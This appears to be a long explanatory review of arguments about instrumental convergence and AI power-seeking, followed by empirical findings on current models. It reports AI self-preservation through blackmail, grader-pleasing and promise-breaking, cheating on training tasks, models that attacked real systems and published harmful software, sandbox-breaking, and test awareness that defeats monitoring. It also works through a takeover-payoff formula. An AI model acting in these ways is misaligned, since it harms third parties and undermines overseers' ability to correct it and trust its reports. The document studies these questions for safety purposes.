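*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. A rational agent takes the means to the goals it has. If an agent that wants to count sand changes its goal to counting clouds, it no longer has the old goal, so it isn't failing to pursue it. That may be right about the agent after the change, but the agent decides whether to change beforehand, when it still wants the sand counted and can foresee that a cloud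 counter won't do it.

### Counting the goals

The arguments so far don't establish how often a goal makes power worth having. Alex Turner, who complained that the two sides in the coffee-robot debate should have been arguing about probabilities, helped formulate the question mathematically.

Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to a single end state, A, where the agent must stay. The right path leads to a further choice among three end states, B, C and D. We don't know what the agent values, so we assign values to the four end states at random. Each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that wants the best end state will go right three times in four. If A is being switched off, most such agents will avoid it, even though none of them places any special value on survival.

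Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version of this. They model the world as a finite set of states. The agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each, and a reward function R fixes how much each state is worth. A number γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. A reward one step away counts for γ times its face value, so an agent with γ close to 1 cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. The power of a state s is then:

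POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total reward, discounted for delay, that the best plan would collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't control it. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. The fraction in front turns the total into something like a reward per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

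In the example, suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. End state A has a power of 1/2, because such a number is 1/2 on average. The room with three doors has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three such numbers. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, and an agent can have it even if there is no one else to have power over.

These figures depend on treating all the states alike. Someone who was certain that the agent wanted only A would have to give A the greatest power of all. Turner and colleagues deal with this through their definition of "most". Imagine writing the rewards on cards and dealing one card to each state, in every possible order. Going right is better for "most" reward functions if the following holds whatever numbers are on the cards:

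number of deals in which right is strictly better ≥ number of deals in which left is strictly better

With four different numbers there are 24 possible deals. The highest card falls on A in 6 of them and somewhere on the right in the other 18. Swapping A's card with B's turns any deal in which A is best into one in which going right is best. Different deals remain different after the swap, so going left can never be best in more deals than going right. The same reasoning works in much larger worlds, as long as the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other with the states renamed.

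Shutdown is unattractive in these models for the same reason. It is usually a state with no exit. A perfectly patient agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, which depends on where it ends up, and shutdown is only one of many possibilities. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but ignoring its usual score. In one position, the player dies by going left, while the other directions leave thousands of possible futures open, so most reward functions favour not going left.

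The result applies to more than avoiding death. A robot of this kind would also tend not to stay forever on one particular spot in the middle of a room. The result also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. At the fork, an agent that considered only its next reward would be as likely to go left as right.

The further step to harm is only a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suspect that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. They state that their results do not prove that a superintelligence will seek power, and they give an example in which the more powerful position is worth choosing for only a third of randomly drawn goals. Their theorem also assumes an agent that plans perfectly in a world it can fully observe. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed these assumptions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*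 (2022). They found that an agent's choices need not be close to perfect if its way of deciding is "retargetable", which means roughly that someone could redirect it to pursue a different outcome.

### Wanting power and seizing it

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for danger needs much more than this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

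1. *Goal realisation*: power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would probably pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control of its future for good.

Bostrom moves directly from the first claim to the second. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The step to the third claim is even larger. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people don't find world domination appealing.

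Another philosopher, Gallow, makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence* without relying on conscience. He admits that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. Likewise, an AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

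Some people reply that acquiring power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right about drawbacks such as lost time, which matter only to an agent that would rather be doing something else. But the chance of failure depends largely on ability, and a superintelligence would be highly capable.

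Heylighen makes the related objection that people who expect convergence imagine an agent with one overriding goal that determines everything else it does. Evolved creatures have many goals and must compromise between them, and he thinks a truly intelligent AI would have to be as flexible. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with nation-states. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of their people.

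These comparisons also don't settle whether an AI would care about people, which is the point in dispute. Thorstad stays out of the bank because he cares about other people. Having several goals would not by itself protect humans. An agent that wanted only paperclips, staples and envelopes would have to compromise between the three, but none of its compromises would leave anything for humans.

Thorstad does offer a reason to expect better of AI. He accepts that some AIs will be misaligned, but says misalignment can be trivial, as in an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to give far too little weight to humans losing control, or want something else so much that it outweighed that loss. He acknowledges that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value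 the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But he points out that such examples often involve very simple systems, and he expects language models not to make such mistakes.

He tried this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best. He told it to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person a tumour to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because it showed only that the model, like the tax lawyer, understood what people would want. We can better judge whether trained systems resemble the theory's single-minded agents at all by testing what they do than by asking them a hypothetical question.

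### What a count of goals can show

Thorstad thinks the theorem doesn't fill the gap either. It concerns whether agents avoid shutdown, which matters mainly when an agent is already doing something that people need to stop. Power in Turner's sense is a good position from which to pursue one's goals. An agent that wanted to save the whales would want to be in a good position to save them, and that would be no reason to fear it.

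Thorstad also shows that it is easy to make the count favour the opposite result. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent can move freely inside Dreamland but can never leave, and everything that happens there is harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of all the options outside, and by the theorem most reward functions then favour going in. For example, if Dreamland had 97 places to settle and the outside world had three, an agent with a random goal would choose Dreamland 97 times in 100.

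Turner and colleagues could accept this result, but then people could make a dangerous AI harmless by offering it Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer, but it means giving up the counting argument, because if a thousand shutdown states are no more attractive than one, the number of states doesn't reliably predict what the agent would do.

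A defender of the thesis can accept the second answer. Most of the goals that people worry about concern the outside world. An agent that wants paperclips has no reason to prefer one way of counting sheep to another, so all of Dreamland's states are equivalent to it. The outside world, however, contains plenty of steel it can make into paperclips. But this defence depends on an assumption about what agents care about, and the theorem was appealing partly because it seemed to need no such assumption.

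Thorstad's remaining objection is that a trained agent's goals are not drawn at random. He gives the example of meeting an old lady who wants to cross the road. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. If he adds blackmail and murder as options, at −150 and −500, a crime has the highest value in three-quarters of the possible ways to assign the four numbers, but he is no more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligence with imperfect but reasonable training could be just as reliable.

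Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that designers will try to choose good rewards, but add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Tarsney (2025) gives a better reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The random draw represents our ignorance of an agent's goals. If agents with most goals would seek power, it is hard to be very confident, before releasing a new and highly capable agent, that training has removed the tendency. Thorstad's example seems reassuring because readers assume he was brought up well, but nobody can yet assume that a superintelligence has been trained well.

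#### Three biases

Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument and asks what follows from it. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, who always chooses rationally and whose desires come from a random draw that doesn't favour any outcome over any other. Given a single choice between any two acts, even exterminating humanity and dancing the Macarena, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second.

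Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more than two acts to choose from or makes several choices in a row. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results mixes outcomes she likes with ones she doesn't, so its value is usually middling, whereas an act with one sure result may be excellent or terrible. The best act is therefore more often one with a predictable result. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's probabilities of choosing each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

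Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can have either of two prizes, and a change in her desires would make her choose the first. If she changes, the only possible outcome is that she has new desires and the first prize. If she stays as she is, she can have either prize. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, there is a two in three chance that the best one involves keeping her desires.

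Finally, Sia prefers choices that lead to more choices. Suppose that each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. By the same reasoning as with the three doors, if there are five prizes, the first is the best only one time in five, so she waits on the first day four times in five.

Gallow doubts that this last bias makes Sia dangerous. He imagines that she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette can lead to many more choices, so she is biased towards playing it, which shows that a bias towards having more options is not the same as a bias towards survival. Killing everyone might not leave her with more options, because dealing with other people creates a lot of decisions. Even if a bias makes an action more likely, the action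 can still be unlikely. People who have to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default.

The most questionable part of the model in Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* is how it samples Sia's desires, and Gallow said in an online discussion of his draft that he would expect an objection there. He assumes that how much Sia likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes any other. The roulette result needs this assumption, because Sia must regard surviving four rounds as quite different from surviving three. Most goals a person would recognise are not like that. An agent that likes a million paperclips will probably like a million and one slightly more, and extra steel and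 energy will help it in nearly every possible future. Gallow asks his critics which distribution of desires he should have used. That is a reasonable request, and Tarsney also lists finding a well-motivated distribution as an unsolved problem.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by not drawing goals at random. It starts from premises about an agent's need to persist, and concludes that humans' ability to override the agent is a disadvantage to it, whatever its goal. If so, the agent has some reason to remove that ability, but the paper leaves open how strong the reason is. An agent might put up with a small disadvantage indefinitely, as most people put up with having a boss who could fire them.

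### Near-absolute power

How much reason an agent has to seek power depends partly on how much power it can get. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how probable it can make them. If one path offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. If the path widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this description, because a dead agent has only one future, in which it does nothing, and a living agent could have much the same future by sitting still. Information fits too, at least when it is free, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

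Gallow had warned that claims like these can be true but trivial. If "power" means an ability with no drawbacks, then of course it is useful, but so are birthday candles with no drawbacks. Tarsney replies that his results have practical consequences. An agent that expects to gain from power will accept some loss or risk to get it, and people would want to know that about an AI before they released it.

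He is less optimistic about using the thesis to predict what agents will do. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which position gives an agent more power. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the others. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a one-in-six chance of each of the others.

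An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one prefers the first position, where it is certain to be happy, to the second, where its chance is five in six. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance is one in two, to the first, where its chance is one in three. We therefore can't predict which position an agent will seek without knowing something about its goals.

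Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, doesn't have this problem. No other position could be better for either agent, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore thinks that the thesis predicts most about AIs with a good chance of gaining such power. Even these AIs might not try if their lives without power were already very good or if they would lose a lot by trying. The thesis predicts much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for total control, and where seeking power is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life. Rough equality matters here, as it did for the AI that rewrote its goals to win Alice's trust.

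Critics can still say that an agent with absolute power need not harm anyone. Tarsney himself imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested something else, the rest would agree. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody is worse off. One person's power comes at another's expense only when they want different things and neither will give way. An agent that wanted people to flourish could also use absolute power for good.

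But this is little comfort to anyone who doubts that AIs will have such goals. People fear an AI close to absolute power, so it hardly helps that the thesis predicts less about weaker ones. Tarsney adds that the exact probabilities may not matter much, since a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

### When an attempt at takeover would pay

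The following calculation is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An agent is considering a takeover, which would succeed with probability p. Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. A peaceful life alongside humans is worth c. The agent may also dislike harming others, and this costs it m if it makes the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The attempt is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − m, which is p − m. Since peace is worth c, the attempt pays only if:

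p > c + m

| Chance of success (p) | Value of peace (c) | Aversion to harm (m) | c + m | Does the attempt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No |

Greater capability raises p, good terms of coexistence, which law and trade might provide, raise c, and humane values raise m. In the first two rows, the agent has the same goals and doesn't mind harming people. It keeps the peace while it is weak and attacks when it is strong, so its early good behaviour would not have predicted what it did later. In the last row, it is just as strong but has some concern for others, and it leaves them alone. If c + m equals 1, the agent would gain nothing from the attempt even if success were certain.

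Russell's coffee robot is an extreme case. Peace is available on excellent terms (c = 0.999), but the robot is certain to win (p = 1) and completely indifferent to its victims (m = 0), so it presses the button. An m of only 0.002 would stop it. When the terms are bad, m must be much larger to prevent an attack. If c is 0.1, an agent with a 0.9 chance of success will attack unless m is at least 0.8.

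People also influence c by how they treat the agent. If they plan to switch it off or retrain it to want something else, peace may be worth very little to it. If c fell to 0.005, a completely indifferent agent would gain by attacking even with a one per cent chance of success. An agent that expects p to rise can also keep the peace for now and attack later, an option the formula leaves out.

Thorstad's bank robbery example fits the same formula. He stipulates that he would get away with it, so p is close to 1, and he refrains because of m. Other people have had less restraint, and for someone full of hatred, harming the victims is part of the reward, which makes m negative. If c is 0.5 and m is −0.2, the attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 0.3. A cruel human might therefore attack at odds that would deter an indifferent machine.

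## How an AI's design shapes its motives, and how current systems behave

Whether an AI would mind harming people depends largely on how its developers make it, so the danger depends on which kinds of general intelligence people are likely to build and what motives each kind tends to have.

### Two ways to do something difficult

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to lie, cheat and kill whenever that serves its goals, unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) grants that this would be a strange thing to expect of a random object, such as a clod of earth. But a random object couldn't run an innovative company for years or invent a new science. An AI that could do these things would have to find the few actions that work among an astronomical number that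 don't. Byrnes thinks that only two explanations of how it finds them work in practice.

One explanation is that the AI has a goal and searches for actions that achieve it. Byrnes calls this consequentialism. Reinforcement learning and planning programs work this way, and they consider any action that helps, whether or not people would approve. Liron, who interviewed Byrnes for the programme *Doom Debates*, gives the example of a toy robot that pushes boxes to a finishing line. Like Russell's coffee robot, it scores more if it gets rid of the human who could stop it, and a simple search through its possible moves is enough to find that strategy.

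According to Byrnes, methods like these turn mild aims into ruthless ones. If the aim is for someone to be happy, the search looks for whatever is most likely to make her happy, which might be drugging her by force. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He says anyone who built such systems in the 2010s will have seen this.

The other explanation is imitation. A model that learns to predict what a skilled person would do next can then do it itself. Most people aren't ruthless, so a model that copies them isn't ruthless by default. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their ability this way, so he isn't surprised that they are mostly pleasant.

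Byrnes is pessimistic because he thinks imitation can't take an AI very far beyond what humans have already written. Either language models will keep relying mainly on imitation, and some other kind of AI will become the first superintelligence, or somebody will find a way to make language models search for outcomes with full force. In both cases, he argues, the superintelligence gets its power from the search, which also makes it ruthless. In February 2026 he expected the other kind of AI to become superintelligent first. Language models have improved a lot since then, especially at mathematics, so the second route now looks more likely than it did, but he says the route hardly matters to his argument. When Liron pressed him for the probability of disaster, he said 90 per cent, with caveats.

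Byrnes thinks that the human brain also runs on reinforcement learning and planning, and that this is how people invented farming and physics with nobody to copy. Yet most people are not ruthless. He attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system, such as wanting to be kind to friends and to impress others. So a mind can be very good at getting what it wants and still care about other people. Byrnes is trying to find out how the brain does this, in the hope that programmers could do the same. He claims that grave harm is likely unless someone makes a special effort, and that nobody yet knows what that effort would involve.

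### Agents that don't maximise

Katja Grace, the founder of the research group AI Impacts, questions whether an AI with a goal must pursue it by every available means. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace observes, as Heylighen does, that no physical machine could be a perfect maximiser, which works out the value of every possible action and always takes the best. Real agents, including people, are at best what Grace calls "pseudo-agents", which tend to bring about a goal but don't take every opportunity to advance it.

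Grace imagines a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. At one end is an ordinary thermostat, and further along is one that also opens and shuts the windows. At the far end is a system that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to control the temperature. Grace thinks that systems near the thermostat end, or "weak pseudo-agents", could do a lot of useful work. For example, a robot might tidy a house using a vast number of fixed reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to make the house tidier, and no reflex would lead it to redesign itself.

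Markets may also discourage companies from building maximisers. If maximisers do terrible things whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they should also do slightly bad things quite often, and customers will notice and buy something tamer. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. Grace doesn't think the market will get this exactly right, because some of the harm will fall on people who aren't customers. Companies will therefore probably sell systems that are more agent-like than is best for everyone.

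A pseudo-agent might still turn itself into a maximiser, because inconsistent preferences waste effort and so give it a reason to make them consistent. Grace doubts that trying to fix them always helps. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is confused about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. It now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

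Some of what Grace imagined in 2022 has happened. In one future described in the essay, AI systems behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, planning and forecasting but not inventing machines to control everybody's brain. Liron, who shares much of Byrnes's pessimism, found that his coding agent works for a while and then stops to wait for the next instruction. He said he was losing his old belief that an AI asked for a cup of coffee would try to take over the universe on the way. Another of Grace's futures, in which customers mainly want systems that don't act in the world at all, hasn't happened, since companies now compete to sell agents.

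Byrnes can accept that today's commercial agents are pseudo-agents. His claim is about systems that could invent whole new sciences, which a collection of reflexes could not do. Grace would reply that nobody has measured how strong the pressure towards maximising is, or how much of it would cause a disaster.

### Characters learned from human writing

Amodei offers a different reason to doubt that AIs will be single-minded. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a huge range of humanlike motives and "personas" from the text they learn to predict. Later training seems mostly to select from these characters, and it can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone. The usual argument that AIs will seek power is that developers train an AI on a great many tasks, that gaining power helps with nearly all of them,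 and that the AI therefore learns to seek power everywhere, including in the real world. Amodei thinks people who accept this mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. Like Heylighen, he also objects that it assumes an agent with one overriding goal.

A humanlike character isn't necessarily a good one, though. Amodei worries that some of the unintended behaviour that training produces will be focused and persistent, and some will be destructive. A model might copy the rebellious machines of science fiction. It might decide that humans deserve to die for the way they treat animals, or conclude that it is inside a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players. It might have a power-hungry personality, as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. Amodei compares these cases with the small fraction of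 people who do severe harm because something went wrong in their brains, their upbringing or their circumstances. He doesn't think any one of these stories is likely, and his case doesn't depend on any particular one.

An accidental discovery about GPT-4o shows how easily a model can develop a bad character. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained the model on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code. In reply to harmless questions unrelated to code, it also began to give violent advice, praise Nazi ideology and claim that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful, compared with none before the training. The figure was about 50 per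 cent for GPT-4.1, a later model, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

The hostility did not appear when Betley and colleagues kept the same flawed answers but had the user ask for insecure code, for example to teach a class. The bad code alone therefore didn't cause it. They suggest that the model responds to the intention behind the answers. Someone who gives a trusting customer sabotaged code is probably malicious, and a malicious person is likely to say other malicious things. They saw a similar effect after training on number sequences that often included 666 and 911.

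They call the resulting harm "non-goal-directed", and praising Nazis to a stranger doesn't seem to advance any goal a model might have. This fits Amodei's account of personas. It also weakens Byrnes's reassurance about imitation, because human writing is full of villains to copy. However, most of the findings concern what models say when asked a question, and a model that talks like a villain might be quite bad at carrying out harmful acts.

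Amodei describes a related case at Anthropic. Researchers told Claude, the company's model, not to cheat on its training tasks, but gave it tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and then behaved destructively in other ways, apparently because it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them find faults in the tasks, so cheating no longer implied that Claude was bad.

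#### Teaching good character

If stories and examples can give a model a bad character, they might also give it a good one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies invented dilemmas in which a model can achieve its goal by acting unethically. In one, a model handling a company's emails learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies had blackmailed people in similar scenes. One wrote that its goal was to serve American interests, which it could no longer do once decommissioned.

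Kutasov and colleagues found a more ordinary cause for this behavior than instrumental convergence. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of conversations, with no cases in which the model could act on its own. They think that the model, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs usually do in such stories. Consistent with this, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. Both explanations may be partly right, since a story about an AI fighting for its survival makes sense to readers because survival is useful.

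The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved well in situations very similar to the test. Its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and more examples of that kind brought it down to about 1 per cent. A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, did just as well with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

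Training the model to advise other people also carried over to its own conduct, a step many humans find difficult. The model trained on advice did better in a broader audit of its behaviour than models trained on the dilemmas themselves. Training on the dilemmas could also make test results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those cases. In a separate experiment, training on made-up documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

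These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to build an AI that minds harming people. But they come mainly from small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They say that aligning a superintelligence is still unsolved. Others at the same company are less optimistic. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

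### What training by results adds

If the search for outcomes makes a mind ruthless, as Byrnes argues, existing models should become more ruthless as developers give them more reinforcement learning.

Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning has had only a small effect so far because models still learn far more from imitation. A model learning to predict text gets a correction at every step, while a model that spends five minutes on a task and then learns only whether it succeeded gets very little information. In an interview, he mentions a finding that if a model makes about a thousand attempts at a problem before reinforcement learning, one of them is usually as good as its first attempt afterward. Choosing one attempt out of a thousand takes about ten yes-or-no decisions, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. He estimates that imitation contributes hundreds or thousands of such decisions. But he adds that he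 doesn't work at an AI company and may not know the latest methods, and a commenter on his essay pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training.

Even a small amount of reinforcement learning seems to change how models treat one another. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play a public-goods game. Four players start with 100 points each, and each either keeps them all or puts them all in a common pool, which is doubled and shared equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of those 100 points, so each player always does better by keeping them. But all four finish with 200 points if everyone contributes, and with 100 if nobody does. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, contributed 20 per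 cent of the time.

Keeping the points is the best selfish choice in a single round, so this might show only that o1 could work that out. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested models over many rounds and let players join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. The o1 models still struggled to cooperate, while some models without reinforcement learning for reasoning kept cooperation going. By contrast, people with higher intelligence scores had learned to cooperate almost fully in repeated games. However, these were early reasoning models, and they differed from the others in more than their reasoning, so it isn't certain that reinforcement learning was responsible.

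#### Pleasing the grader

Following one model through its training makes the effect easier to isolate. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's work. A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to get a high score from the grader will behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To find out which kind of model o3 was, the researchers needed a case where the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

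Researchers made two copies each of an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run, which included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained the other copy on documents with those two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to do a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

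| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be honest, and it kept its promise nine times in ten when it believed that honesty would score well. The researchers also tested harmless habits, such as whether to use double or single quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions on average followed the grader's supposed preference more than the earlier ones did, though the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. The relative weight the models gave to users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more obedient in general.

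This supports Byrnes more directly than any other evidence from 2025 and 2026. A model trained partly on results came to give less weight to its developers' wishes when these conflicted with its score. The result is also a concrete example of his warning that "it's bad to lie" may turn into something else. But aiming for a high score is very different from aiming to rule the world. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in an extreme case such a model might try to seize control of the process that gives out rewards, and the argument about power would then apply again, but they did not observe this. They also point out that nobody knows what such a model would do when it believes no grader is present, which is a more immediate problem.

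### Reckless pursuit of a task

Between January and July 2026, several of Anthropic's models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In July Anthropic described three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of the exercise. By September it had found a fourth incident and changed its view of how far it could rely on the models' statements.

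Anthropic's new assessment found that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and kept trying to complete the task even when this could do harm. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To see how much this belief mattered, Anthropic re-ran the model from various points in the incident with different evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the task were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

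People also reason their way to convenient conclusions. A driver who badly wants to catch a train is likely to decide that the lights were still amber. The model's reasoning was uncomfortably persuasive. One of Anthropic's newer automatic monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the incident because it treated the surroundings as simulated.

Other models behaved differently. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not, but stopped its attack when it found its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the exercise allowed this. When Anthropic re-ran the case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

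Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. By contrast, Ma reports that OpenAI's agents deceived their researchers. In Anthropic's account, the models look similar to Russell's coffee robot, putting too much weight on the task and too little on the people in the way. Anthropic has an interest in how its own products are judged, but it revised its account to be less favourable to itself and has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

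#### Are newer models better?

More capable models are not always more reckless. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and for another new model, Claude Opus 5. A different test measured how often models used passwords or files from outside a test environment that the testers had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5 did this in 39 per cent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did it in 3.1 per cent despite being better at finding security flaws.

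Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. But it found that more alignment training reduced such reasoning in a separate test, which may explain some of the improvement. If so, this is evidence against the idea that recklessness has to grow with capability.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96 per cent of cases in one alignment test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested. Its test results may therefore not show how it usually behaves. Amodei reports that an earlier model behaved worse when researchers altered its inner workings so that it believed nobody was testing it. So the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent could reflect better motives, better detection of tests, or both. The difference matters because a model like the late version of o3 would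 behave well in a test because it was being tested.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model more willing to take harmful actions. In the simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. It is hard to blame them for that, or to know what they would have done if they had been wrong.

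### Accidents and aims

A model can do harm by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing the right one erratically. The traditional argument for danger concerns the first kind of failure. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much of models' failure is of each kind, and how the proportions change as models improve.

They asked each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its errors into two parts:

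error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. A kitchen scale that always reads 2 grams too high has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A scale that reads 2 grams too high half the time and 2 grams too low the other half has the same squared error, but its readings are right on average, so all of the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues then define

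error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

which is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

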